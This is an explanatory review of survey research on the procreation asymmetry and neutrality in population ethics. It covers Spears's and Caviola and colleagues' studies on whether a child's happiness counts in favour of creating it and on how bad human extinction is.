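# What surveys of ordinary people show about the procreation asymmetry and human extinction

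## The procreation asymmetry, human extinction and what a survey can test

The procreation asymmetry is the view that the misery a child would suffer counts against creating it, while the happiness it would enjoy does not count in favour. Surveys have found that few ordinary people hold the strict version, on which a child's future happiness gives no reason at all to create it. Yet most people do not find human extinction uniquely bad. They see a greater loss in going from no catastrophe to near-extinction than in going from near-extinction to extinction, unless the question first describes a long and very happy future for the survivors.

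The asymmetry belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to judge outcomes that differ in how many people exist or in who exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson put forward both of its claims in *Utilitarianism and new generations* (1967), and McMahan (1981) named the pair "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*. The first claim is that if a person's life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason not to create them. The second is that if the life would be worth living, that provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create them.

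Without the words in brackets, the claim is the strict asymmetry, but including them makes it also cover the weak asymmetry, on which a happy life gives some reason to create it, but less than an equally miserable life gives against. Someone who tells a researcher that a child's happiness counts a little in favour of having it therefore rejects the strict version but doesn't contradict McMahan's 1981 wording. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, restated the view without the bracketed words and argued that the weak version is easier to defend, because it could rest on the familiar moral difference between harming someone and failing to benefit them.

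In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) discusses a closely related idea about value, which he calls the intuition of neutrality. He quotes Narveson's 1973 remark that "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome defines the intuition as the view that a world containing an extra person with a good life is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without that person. "Neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good". If adding Ben at welfare level 5 and adding him at level 6 were each exactly as good as not adding him, the two additions would be equally good, yet Ben is better off at level 6. Broome also allows that the intuition may have an upper limit, since some people who are neutral about ordinary good lives may welcome an extremely good one. A survey respondent who approves of adding an ecstatically happy person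 may therefore still be neutral about adding a contented one.

### Reasons, value and duty

A survey has to separate three questions that people often confuse: whether something is a reason for an act, whether it makes the world better, and whether the act is permitted or required. In an example of Broome's, a couple could have a child whose life would be good, but they decide that their own lives will go better without one. Few people would think they act wrongly. One explanation is that the child's happiness gave them no reason to have it; another is that it gave them a reason, but their own interests outweighed it. Broome thinks most of us accept the first explanation. A survey that asked only whether the couple did wrong could not show which explanation people accept, because both lead to the answer "no".

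Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, therefore asked respondents whether facts about a child's life count as reasons for or against having it, and did not ask about permissibility. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, mostly studied judgements of value, meaning which outcome people think is better. They point out that a person may think one state of the world better than another and still deny that anyone must, or even may, bring it about. Philosophers dispute how the three questions are linked, so an answer to one is only indirect evidence about the others.

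### From the asymmetry to extinction

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, notes that the asymmetry seems to bear not only on family planning but also on how strong our reasons are to prevent human extinction.

1. The happiness a possible person would enjoy is no reason to create that person, and the world is no worse without it.
2. Extinction kills everyone alive at the time, and it also prevents the birth of everyone who would have come later.
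3. The happiness that those later people would have enjoyed therefore does not count against extinction.
4. That leaves the deaths and suffering of the living, and a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone causes almost as much of both.
5. Extinction is therefore only a little worse than near-extinction, and the loss of the happy lives to come is no great loss.

The third step matters because so many people could live in the future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, which is more than a million for each person alive today. If those people's happiness counts, it could outweigh every other consideration.

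Some philosophers go further and claim that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. They argue that among billions of future people, a few are bound to be miserable. Since their misery counts against creating them and the happiness of the rest counts for nothing, it would be better if nobody came after us. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, attributes this argument to Nils Holtug and rejects it. The argument assumes that adding something neutral to something bad must give a bad total, which anyone who accepts neutrality has grounds to deny.

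Mogensen's example compares three worlds. World A contains one person at welfare level 5, on a scale where lives below zero are not worth living. World B adds two people at level 1. Neutrality implies that A is not better than B. World C contains the same three people as B, but one newcomer is at −1 and the other is at 5. C is plausibly better than B, since one person loses two units and another gains four. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which would contradict neutrality. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a life not worth living along with a happy one.

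The argument for the more modest conclusion, that extinction is no great loss, has a different weakness. Its fourth step assumes that once we set aside the happiness of the unborn, only the harm to the living is left. But someone who accepts the asymmetry can value humanity's survival for reasons that do not require happy lives to be worth creating for their own sake. Johann Frick defended the asymmetry in his doctoral dissertation, yet Mogensen lists him among those who regard humanity itself as something valuable that we should conserve. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, bases concern for the human future on attachments we already have, which he says give us reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. Greaves explains in a review of the book that the reasons of interest arise because many of our activities have value only if humanity survives long after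 we are gone.

Ordinary people seem to have such grounds in mind too. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66 and 70 per cent of respondents in their American and Chinese samples thought extinction within the next hundred years would be a bad outcome. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to fulfil a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Respondents who endorsed the duty to future generations might have been concerned about the happiness of the unborn. But the loss of progress is a separate reason, which someone who believes in the strict asymmetry can consistently accept.

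Filling the gap in this way creates a problem if the person also accepts neutrality. Mogensen shows that neutral additions can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Suppose again that there is one person, at level 5. In a second world, that person rises to 6 and a newcomer lives at level 1. In a third, both live at level 5. The third world is better than the second, since it has more welfare, equally shared. Neutrality implies that the third world is not better than the original one. So the second is not better than the original either, although the original person gained and the only other change was a supposedly neutral addition. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". It could in principle cancel whatever good there is in humanity's survival, so a defender of the asymmetry who wants to call extinction a great loss must do more than name something else of value.

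### Why it matters what people find intuitive

The case for the procreation asymmetry relies heavily on its intuitive appeal, so surveys are relevant to it even though philosophers do not normally settle questions by counting opinions. McMahan wrote in 1981 that common sense approves the asymmetry, and in 2009 that it is intuitively compelling but extraordinarily hard to justify. A survey can test the opening claim of McMahan's (2012) *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, that most people are sceptical that the prospect of a good life is a reason to create someone.

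Several defences also start from the intuition. According to Aaron, Melinda Roberts and Niko Kolodny take the asymmetry for granted and try to fit it into a coherent account of population ethics, rather than deriving it from independent premises. Roberts concedes, in a passage Spears quotes, that further work on behalf of the asymmetry makes little sense unless we find it highly intuitive. If most people do not, these defences lose some of their support, though the asymmetry could still be true.

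Some philosophers use "intuition" to mean an impression that comes before belief and may persist even after a person learns it is mistaken, as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that their studies mostly record beliefs. A respondent who at first finds the asymmetry compelling but answers against it after reflection is therefore recorded as rejecting it.

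### What three survey questions can show

The experiments use three kinds of question. The first is whether a child's happiness is a reason to have the child, and the second is whether an added happy person improves the world. The third comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. The first difference is the gap in badness between no catastrophe and near-extinction, and the second difference is the gap between near-extinction and extinction. Schubert and colleagues call extinction uniquely bad if the second difference is greater.

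| View | Is a child's happiness a reason to have it? | Does an added happy person improve the world? | Which difference is greater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict asymmetry | No, though its misery is a reason against | No, though an added miserable person makes it worse | Either |
| Weak asymmetry | Yes, but a weaker one than equal misery gives against | Yes, but by less than an equally miserable person worsens it | Either |
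| Symmetry | Yes, as strong as the one equal misery gives against | Yes, by as much as an equally miserable person worsens it | Either |

The predictions about added people hold only for respondents whose judgements of value match their judgements about reasons. It is also hard to distinguish the weak asymmetry from symmetry, because the test requires a happy life that is as good as the miserable life is bad. Respondents may not picture an "especially good" life as being as far above zero as an "especially bad" one is below it.

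Parfit's comparison does not distinguish believers in the strict asymmetry from believers in symmetry. Someone who holds the strict asymmetry may judge the second difference greater because extinction would end every human project and tradition, while a believer in symmetry may judge the first greater because she expects the future to contain as much misery as happiness, or doubts that the survivors of a near-extinction would ever recover. Because answers depend on forecasts and other values as well as on any view about creating happy people, the finding that most respondents do not consider extinction uniquely bad is no evidence that they hold the asymmetry.

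### Panels, designs and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Most of the respondents came from online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires or do other short tasks for pay. Spears used Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Coleman and colleagues used Prolific and Lucid. These panels reach a wider range of people than the undergraduates who take part in many laboratory experiments, but they are not random samples of a country. In the main British sample of Schubert and colleagues, for example, only 35 per cent of the 1,251 people were women. The percentages from these studies may therefore not hold for the general public.

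In a within-person design, each respondent answers both versions of a question, for instance about a happy child and about a miserable one, so the researcher can count how many individuals give the asymmetric pair of answers. One answer may influence the next. Spears tested this by randomly varying which life respondents saw first, expecting that those who saw the miserable life first would compare the two cases before judging the happy one. In a between-person design, each respondent sees only one version, chosen at random, and the researcher compares the groups. Neither version can influence answers to the other, and any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. But the researcher can't tell how many individuals hold the asymmetry, because nobody answers both versions.

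Several of the studies also use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* as a simple measure of whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. It consists of three trick sums. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball therefore costs 5 cents. Most people think at once of 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

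The test is relevant here because Chappell (2016) claims, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, that the asymmetry is intuitive only at first sight and loses its appeal on reflection. If so, people who reflect more should be less inclined to endorse it. Researchers can check this by comparing high scorers with low scorers, but high scorers are also better at arithmetic and may differ in other ways that affect their moral views. A more reliable method is to give the sums to a random half of the respondents just before the moral question and to the other half afterwards. If doing the sums makes people think more carefully, a difference between the halves shows how careful thinking affects their answers.

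## Surveys asking whether a child's happiness is a reason to have it

Spears, an economist at the University of Texas, asked Americans in the autumn of 2014 whether a child's future happiness counts morally in favour of having it, and nearly four in five said it does. They read about a couple with two children and a happy family. The woman is not pregnant, and the couple sees reasons for and against conceiving another child. Spears then listed seven facts the couple might somehow learn, and asked whether each should morally influence the decision.

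Only two of the facts mattered for the test. One said the child would have "an especially good and happy life", well worth living, and the other said it would have an especially bad life, full of pain and not worth living. Spears added the other five, such as the couple soon inheriting a fortune or the child being especially good at sports, to help people get used to an odd kind of question.

In Study 1a respondents judged whether each fact was an ethical reason in favour of having the child, an ethical reason against, or ethically irrelevant. The instructions stressed that a fact could count without settling the matter. In Study 1b a new group rated only the two key facts, on a nine-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Spears treated any rating other than the midpoint as a judgement that the fact counts.

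| Which life counts morally? | Study 1a (n = 232) | Study 1b (n = 186) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the good life and the bad life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life (strict asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |

These figures exclude the roughly 10 per cent of respondents who gave perverse answers, such as that a good life is a reason not to have the child. Spears took these respondents to be inattentive.

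He writes that the strict asymmetry was so rare that he could not statistically distinguish its share from that of the view that neither life matters. That is true of Study 1a, where 29 people gave answers that fit the strict asymmetry and 20 gave answers that fit the other view. But in Study 1b the numbers were 28 and 13, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the two views were equally common. The strict asymmetry was still a small minority view in both studies.

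The top row of the table includes people who believe in the weak asymmetry as well as people who believe in symmetry. There is some sign of the weak asymmetry in Study 1b, where respondents on average rated the bad life as a stronger reason against having a child than the good life was for having one.

In Study 1a, about 17 per cent of women gave answers matching the strict asymmetry, compared with about 7 per cent of men. Spears did not design the study to explain this difference, but he suggests that men may underestimate the burdens of bearing and raising children, which fall mostly on women, and that the politics of abortion may have influenced some answers. If so, some respondents were considering more than the child's happiness, although the instructions asked them to consider each fact on its own.

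### Lives rated from 0 to 10

"Especially good" is vague, and some respondents may have taken it to mean little more than "not bad". Spears therefore used a ladder in Study 2, which he ran in early 2015, with 10 as the best possible life and 0 as the worst. Respondents first practised by placing themselves, the average American and two other kinds of people on it. They then read the same story about the couple, but learned only that the child would certainly have a life at a given step. Each respondent judged a life at just one step, which Spears chose at random.

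Spears fitted straight lines to the answers of all 426 respondents. Writing *Q* for the child's quality of life, the lines are:

- percentage counting the life in favour = −1.6 + 5.43 × *Q*
- percentage counting the life against = 74.7 − 8.63 × *Q*

The first line predicts that about 53 per cent (−1.6 + 54.3) will count the best life in favour, and the second predicts that about 75 per cent will count the worst life against. The lines are only approximations, since the second predicts that a negative percentage will count the best life against. Aaron estimated from Spears's graphs that the actual share in favour of the best life was about 47 per cent.

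Respondents counted lives at steps 8 to 10 in favour of having the child more often than lives at steps 6 or 7, and the difference was statistically significant. At step 7, the fitted line has only 36 per cent counting the life in favour. The difference is hard to reconcile with the strict asymmetry, on which a wonderful life gives no more reason to have a child than a fairly good one. The results do fit the idea, which Broome allows for, that people are neutral about ordinary good lives but welcome an extremely good one.

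Support for the best life is far lower than in Study 1, where 78 or 79 per cent counted the happy life in favour. Aaron points out that Spears does not discuss the drop. Inattention does not explain it, because the fitted figure is still between 50 and 56 per cent among the 239 respondents who later recalled which step they had read about and that the woman was not pregnant. The difference also cannot be explained by the fact alone that people in Study 1 had a miserable life to compare with the happy one, since 76 per cent of those in Study 1a who came to the happy life first still counted it in favour.

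The wording is a more likely cause. Study 1 described a life full of joy, while Study 2 gave a number. Spears also changed the third answer, which in Study 1a was only that the fact was ethically irrelevant. Study 2 added that the fact "might matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality". People who think a child's happiness is a good reason to have it, but not a moral one, had no obvious answer in Study 1a but could choose this one in Study 2. The 79 per cent may therefore include people who do not see a moral reason.

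Nobody in Study 2 judged both the best and the worst life, so Spears could not count how many people held the strict asymmetry. But if, as the fitted figures indicate, 75 per cent count the worst life as a reason against having the child and 53 per cent count the best life as a reason in favour, then at least 22 per cent must count only the worst life. At most 47 per cent can, since the other 53 per cent count the best life in favour. The strict asymmetry is therefore a minority view, but more common than Study 1 suggests.

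The gap might also be a sign of the weak asymmetry. With each step up the ladder, the share in favour rises by 5.4 percentage points while the share against falls by 8.6, and Spears found that the difference between the two rates was statistically significant. But these shares count respondents and don't measure how strong each one thought the reasons were, so the same gap would appear if some respondents held the strict asymmetry and all the others believed in symmetry. Spears adds that respondents may not space the steps of the ladder evenly. The ratings in Study 1b are better evidence for the weak asymmetry, since they at least measured the strength of the reasons as each respondent saw it.

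Respondents could have been thinking that a happy child may also be good for its parents. In Study 3, run in 2018 with 264 new respondents, Spears repeated the ladder question and told a random half that every other person would be "just as well off whether the parents have the baby or not". If people had been counting the benefit to the family, this should have reduced support for happy lives. It made no detectable difference, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. But the study had only 12 people for each combination of step and wording, so the added sentence could have made the rise in support half as steep without Spears detecting it.

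### Does reflection weaken the asymmetry?

Spears also argues that the asymmetry appeals to people mainly when they answer without much thought. His first evidence is that people's answers varied with the order of the questions. In Study 1a, 80 per cent of those who saw the miserable life first counted both lives, compared with 68 per cent of those who saw the happy life first.

The order mainly affected people with low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the three trick sums. Seeing the happy life first cut the share counting both lives by about 27 percentage points among people who got none of the sums right, compared with an estimated 2 points among those who got all three right. Study 1b showed a similar pattern, with a p-value of 0.075. If order affected high and low scorers equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large in 7.5 per cent of such studies, and researchers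 usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent.

Low scorers who saw the miserable life first may have compared the two cases, as Spears supposes. Or they may have answered carelessly, marking the first life as relevant and then marking the next one the same way. In that case the order effect would have little to do with reflection.

Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, also writes that people who answered the tricky sums correctly were more likely to reject the asymmetry. The appendix to his original paper does not support this for Study 1a. Among respondents who saw the miserable life first, each extra correct sum was associated with a 7-point *lower* chance of counting the happy life and an approximately 4-point higher chance of giving the strict asymmetry, though the second estimate was not statistically significant. Among those who saw the happy life first, the chance of giving the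 strict asymmetry was about 1 point lower per correct sum. High scorers' answers depended less on the order, but high scorers were not generally more opposed to the asymmetry.

Study 2 allows a better test, because Spears had a random half of the respondents do the sums just before the question about the child and the rest do them afterwards. Support rose more steeply as the child's life improved among those who did the sums first. Aaron reads the graph as showing that about 56 per cent of them counted the best life as a reason to have the child, against 38 per cent of the others. Only about 19 people in each half judged that life, so the gap amounts to three or four respondents. Across all the steps, the difference in steepness had a p-value of 0.077. Spears notes that his theory predicted the direction, which would justify a less demanding test. As he also expected, doing the sums first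 had no such effect on reasons against having the child. The result is suggestive, but the study needs repeating with more people.

Spears took the method from Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012). Their paper, *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, found that people who did the sums first gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, meaning answers that favour the best overall result. An entry under the same title in FORRT's atlas of replications lists two attempts to reproduce that finding, both of which failed.

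It is also unclear what the test scores measure. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that scores on problems with no tempting wrong answer can predict utilitarian judgements just as well. If so, the link between test scores and moral views may not come from a habit of correcting first impressions.

### Greene's principle about unfamiliar problems

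Even a clear finding that reflection weakens the asymmetry would not show that it is false, because careful thought can also lead people astray. Spears therefore adds a principle from the psychologist Joshua Greene. *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene 2014) starts from the claim that automatic moral reactions work well only where trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or a person's own experience. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar when none of these has given us enough experience with it. He argues that it would then be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts were reliable, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning.

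Spears thinks population ethics is clearly unfamiliar in this sense, since nobody has long experience of policies that change the size of the human population or the risk of extinction. If reflection also weakens the asymmetry, Greene's principle gives us a reason to trust the intuition less, not just to note that some people lack it.

But Spears's respondents judged a couple deciding whether to have a third child, which is a very familiar decision. A defender of the principle could answer that even this decision is unfamiliar in the respect that matters. Parents who have a miserable child see it suffer, but they never see the happiness of a child they didn't conceive, so trial and error could hardly correct a tendency to ignore that happiness.

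In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) doubts that anyone can draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar problems. Almost every decision combines well-practised responses with something new, and people differ in what they have experienced. Climate change may be unfamiliar to most of us but not to the daughter of climate scientists. Dale argues that letting people judge for themselves would not help much, because they are poor at telling how far their own reactions rest on relevant experience. Procreation raises the same difficulty, since it is more familiar to a mother of four than to a student who has never thought about children.

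Greene's principle therefore needs firm evidence that reflection weakens the asymmetry and a way of showing that the choice is unfamiliar, and Spears's studies supply neither. The case against the asymmetry's popularity rests instead on how many people said that happiness counts, which is the part Aaron disputes.

### Aaron's objections

The couple in the story are undecided, presumably because they have worries, for example that the child might be seriously ill, or so unhappy that caring for it would take time from their other two children. News that the child will be very happy removes such worries. Aaron points out that a respondent could welcome the news for this reason without thinking that happiness is itself a reason to create anyone. This respondent would probably answer "in favour", since the only other options were "against" and "irrelevant".

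Study 2 gives some evidence against this explanation. A life at step 6 or 7 already seems good enough to rule out the worst outcomes people fear, yet respondents more often counted even better lives in favour. Relief might explain part of that rise if people thought a life at step 7 could still include a serious illness, but this becomes less plausible at higher steps.

Aaron's other main suggestion, that happiness might offset the reasons against having a child without being a reason in favour, is harder to rule out. Defenders of the strict asymmetry need this idea anyway, because every life contains some pain. If pain counts against creating a life and joy has no effect, there is a reason against having any child. Frick avoids that conclusion by holding that joy can weaken the reason that pain provides without being a reason to create the life. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity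 Problem*, similarly holds that happiness gives a reason that can permit us to create a life but cannot require us to.

A respondent who thinks this way would also answer "in favour", because they neither find happiness irrelevant nor count it against having the child. This reasoning also fits the results of Study 2, because more joy can offset more pain. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. To overturn the main result and make the strict asymmetry the majority view in Study 1a, at least 88 of the 172 people who counted both lives would have to have done so, in addition to the 29 who gave the asymmetric answer.

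Aaron also objects to Study 3. Respondents learned that the rest of the family would be just as well off, but not that the parents knew this. Many people think that our beliefs can give us reasons to act, as when a doctor is convinced that a medicine will cure her patient. Respondents might therefore think that the parents have a reason to have the child if they expect it to bring them joy. This seems a less likely source of error, and a sentence about what the parents believe would remove it. Aaron adds that even if nobody is worse off, the parents might neglect a duty to look after their existing children themselves, and the new child's happiness might offset that concern.

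He also notes that Spears did not separate out religious reasons for having children, which philosophers usually set aside when discussing the asymmetry. A general religious duty to have children would not explain the results of Study 2, since it would apply equally to a life at step 6 and one at step 9. But some believers may think that God wants happy people in particular to exist.

### Spears's reply

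Spears grants that no questionnaire is perfect and that the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible is almost certainly not a number in his paper. He wanted to test whether a robust and widely shared intuition supports the asymmetry. He argues that intuitions are supposed to come before theory, and he doubts that this one does if it takes so much philosophical sophistication to isolate. Support for the asymmetry is partial whether a quarter, a half or three quarters of people have the intuition, and if Aaron is right, that support is easy to shift.

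This reply works well against anyone who says the asymmetry is obvious to common sense, but less well as a defence of the survey, because even a simple intuition can require a subtle test. Most English speakers know when to say "a" and when to say "the", but few can state the rule, and a badly designed quiz could make it look as if they don't know. Similarly, people might feel that a couple has no reason to create a happy child and still choose "in favour" because no other option on the questionnaire is closer to what they think.

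An obvious improvement would be to offer more answer options, such as one saying that the child's happiness makes it acceptable to have the child but is no reason to do so. Aaron suspects this would not be enough, because people may sense that there is more reason overall to have the child without knowing which consideration is responsible. He recommends further thought experiments that isolate the child's happiness from everything else. Spears wrote that such experiments would be feasible and that he would be excited to read them, but nobody appears to have published one.

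Spears's own later work on population ethics has been mostly formal. The research list of PWI, his group at the University of Texas, includes several papers that derive ways of ranking populations from abstract principles. He also presents his view of new lives to a general audience in *After the Spike* (2025), a book with the economist Michael Geruso about the prospect of a shrinking world population. Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, describes one of the book's principles as the claim that more good lives make the world better, other things being equal. A critic in the same discussion replied that more people also means more depression, torture and war. Chappell points out that Spears and Geruso do not rely on that principle alone, since they also argue that a shrinking population would make the average life worse. Someone who sees no reason to create happy people could accept that argument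 and still reject the principle.

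## Surveys asking whether an added person makes the world better

In two experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans whether more good lives make the world better. The experiments left out parents, families and anyone's decision to have a child.

The 157 respondents in Study 2a first learned a happiness scale that runs from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (feeling neither good nor bad) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). They then pictured a world of one million people, all at 0, and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person, from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). Everyone first rated an added person at 0 and then, in random order, one at +100 and one at −100.

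In Study 2b, each of 369 new respondents rated either the happy or the unhappy newcomer, and then a neutral one. Each pictured a world that was either empty or already held 10 billion neutral people.

| World before the addition | Happy person | Unhappy person | Unhappy person, reversed | Neutral person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million neutral people (2a) | 5.06 | 3.08 | 4.92 | 4.23 |
| Nobody (2b) | 5.64 | 2.38 | 5.62 | 4.25 |
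| 10 billion neutral people (2b) | 4.74 | 3.14 | 4.86 | 4.04 |

The reversed figure is 8 minus the rating of the unhappy person, so a 3, one step below the midpoint, becomes a 5, one step above it. If adding an unhappy person is as bad as adding a happy one is good, the reversed figure should equal the rating of the happy person. The two were close in all three worlds, and neither study found a statistically significant difference between them. The researchers had expected misery to count for more than happiness. The results fit neutrality even less well, since it implies a rating of 4 for the happy person, and the average was well above 4 in each world.

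### What the ratings leave open

The researchers did not preregister either study, meaning they did not publish an analysis plan in advance. This matters less than usual because the result went against their own prediction. A more serious concern is that a real difference may not be statistically significant. In the world of 10 billion, the published figures are compatible with misery counting for up to 0.4 points more than happiness, which is over half of the 0.74 points by which the happy person raised the rating above the midpoint. In Study 2a, the figures are compatible with a difference of only up to about 0.1 points in that direction.

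The midpoint may also be the wrong baseline. Respondents thought adding a neutral person made the world slightly better, so part of the happy person's rating may reflect the addition of a person rather than that person's happiness. Measured from the neutral person's rating in Study 2a, the happy person raises the rating by 0.83 and the unhappy person lowers it by 1.15. The corresponding figures are 1.39 and 1.87 for the empty world, and 0.70 and 0.90 for the full one. All three differences are in the direction of the weak asymmetry, though only the individual answers could show whether they are larger than chance would produce.

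Caviola and colleagues write that the symmetry survives when they control for the rating of the neutral person. Their analysis adjusts for differences between respondents but still measures both additions from 4, so it does not address this point. In Study 2a, the p-value is 0.22 with or without the control.

An average can also hide a large minority who are neutral. In Study 2a, ratings of the happy person had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 0.99. At least 53 per cent of respondents must have answered above 4, because a smaller group could not have raised the average to 5.06 without a wider spread of answers. Nearly all the rest may have answered "equally good". For the world of 10 billion, the average was lower and the spread wider, so almost two thirds could have given that answer. Most people in Study 2a therefore rejected neutrality, but the same may not be true of respondents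 who pictured a world of 10 billion.

A reader of *the psychology of population ethics*, a forum post by the researchers, asked whether respondents were judging only the newcomer's own life. In the reader's experience, it is very hard to stop people from thinking about the effects on parents and society. The empty world partly addresses this concern, since it has nobody else to benefit or suffer. Respondents rated the happy person higher in that world than in any other, the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly valued newcomers for what they do for others.

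Someone who gives symmetrical ratings may still believe in something like an asymmetry about duty. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may think creating a miserable person is forbidden, while creating a happy one is admirable but not required.

### How many happy people it takes to outweigh the miserable

Respondents gave much more weight to misery when the same researchers asked about whole populations. In Study 1a, 474 respondents imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. The researchers asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Respondents who instead considered how much of each person's life had to be happy gave almost the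 same figure, 75 per cent.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love. Study 1c therefore used mild feelings and stipulated that they were equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would regard the two hours together as neutral. The average fell to 62 per cent. The most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should give, and 37 per cent of respondents answered either 50 or 51. The average thus combines a large group who weighed the two equally with others who wanted a clear surplus of happiness.

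These answers also count against the strict asymmetry. If happy lives add no value, a world that contains misery cannot be better than no world at all, however large the share of happy people. The results fit the weak asymmetry better, with suffering weighing about one and a half times as much as equally intense happiness.

But Study 1b is a reason not to treat the percentages as exchange rates. Its 356 respondents saw the scale from −100 to +100, and the researchers varied whether each group's happiness or unhappiness was mild or extreme.

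| | Extreme unhappiness | Mild unhappiness |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | 72% must be happy | 62% must be happy |
| Mild happiness | 82% must be happy | 65% must be happy |

The scale gave +100 as the best bliss imaginable and −1 as an example of very mild unhappiness. Read literally, one blissful person would outweigh 99 mildly unhappy ones, yet in the top right-hand cell respondents wanted 62 per cent of people to be blissful. That answer implies that a unit of suffering has more than 160 times the weight of a unit of happiness, while the answer for mild happiness and mild unhappiness implies less than twice the weight. Nobody is likely to hold both views. Many respondents were probably naming the share of happy people they would expect in a decent world, without weighing total happiness against total suffering.

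The economist Stijn Bruers raised a related objection when he evaluated the paper for the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research. According to Reinstein, who summarised the reviews, Bruers suggested also asking what percentages would make the world "overall negative". People might want a clear majority of unhappy people before calling a world bad, just as they want a clear majority of happy people before calling it good. They would consider a range of worlds in between neither good nor bad. Their view would then be symmetrical, and Studies 1 and 2 would no longer conflict.

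Caviola and colleagues propose a different explanation, that people judge a change to a population differently from a population as a whole. On their account, people asked about adding one person consider whether that life is good or bad, but when asked about a whole world they consider the final balance and set a minimum standard for it. People may sincerely hold both judgements, but the two are hard to combine, because adding 1,000 people to an empty world produces a world of 1,000 people. If each happy addition is as good as each unhappy one is bad, a world with 510 happy people and 490 unhappy ones should be slightly better than an empty one.

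The researchers have not tested their explanation. One test would be to ask people whether adding a happy person and an equally unhappy person at the same time makes the world better, worse or equally good. If people judge changes symmetrically, they should answer "equally good". If they answer "worse", the symmetry in Study 2 may come from rating each added person separately.

Some preliminary studies by the same team suggest that people demand a larger share of happy people in a mixed population when asked whether they would push a button to create it than when asked only to judge its value. The researchers caution that the wording may explain part of the difference. If it does not, surveys about value will tend to understate how much people worry about creating misery.

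### Larger and smaller populations

Extinction would prevent far more than one life, so questions about one added person are a poor model of it. In Study 3a, 789 respondents chose between two civilisations that would each last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Half the respondents were told that everyone in both civilisations was equally happy, and the other half that everyone was equally unhappy. The civilisations had several Earth-like planets, and the instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages. Respondents later made the same choices for people whose lives were neutral. In the table, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger one.

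| Number of people alive at any one time | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

The preference for more happy people weakened as the populations being compared got larger, and it reversed when the choice was between one billion and ten billion. The preference for fewer unhappy people got stronger. Caviola and colleagues call this difference asymmetric scope sensitivity.

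The trend may simply reflect a dislike of very large populations, however happy they are, because ratings in the neutral column fall too. Several respondents wrote that they were worried about overcrowding despite the instructions. Compared with neutral lives, happy lives raised the preference for the larger civilisation by 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 points, while unhappy lives lowered it by 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16. Once we allow for the general dislike of size, the effect of misery therefore did not grow with the numbers, but it was more than three times as large as the effect of happiness in every row. Respondents may have imagined the misery as more intense than the happiness, since Study 3a did not make the two equal, and this could explain some of the gap.

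The two civilisations differed in how many people were alive at once, but both lasted for millions of years, so a preference for one billion people over ten billion also does not show that people would accept a shorter future. When the researchers asked for the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation, the median answer was 100 rather than zero. They suspect that some respondents wanted humanity to continue even if people were unhappy.

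An earlier study, Spears's *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), found a similar pattern. Participants ranked populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. Caviola and colleagues report that 46 per cent ranked the larger population higher when the lives were excellent, but only 35 per cent did when they were good. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent ranked the smaller population higher. Only 12 per cent were indifferent between a larger and a smaller population with the same quality of life. Some participants said they were concerned about overpopulation, so the low figure for good lives is weak evidence that people see no value in them.

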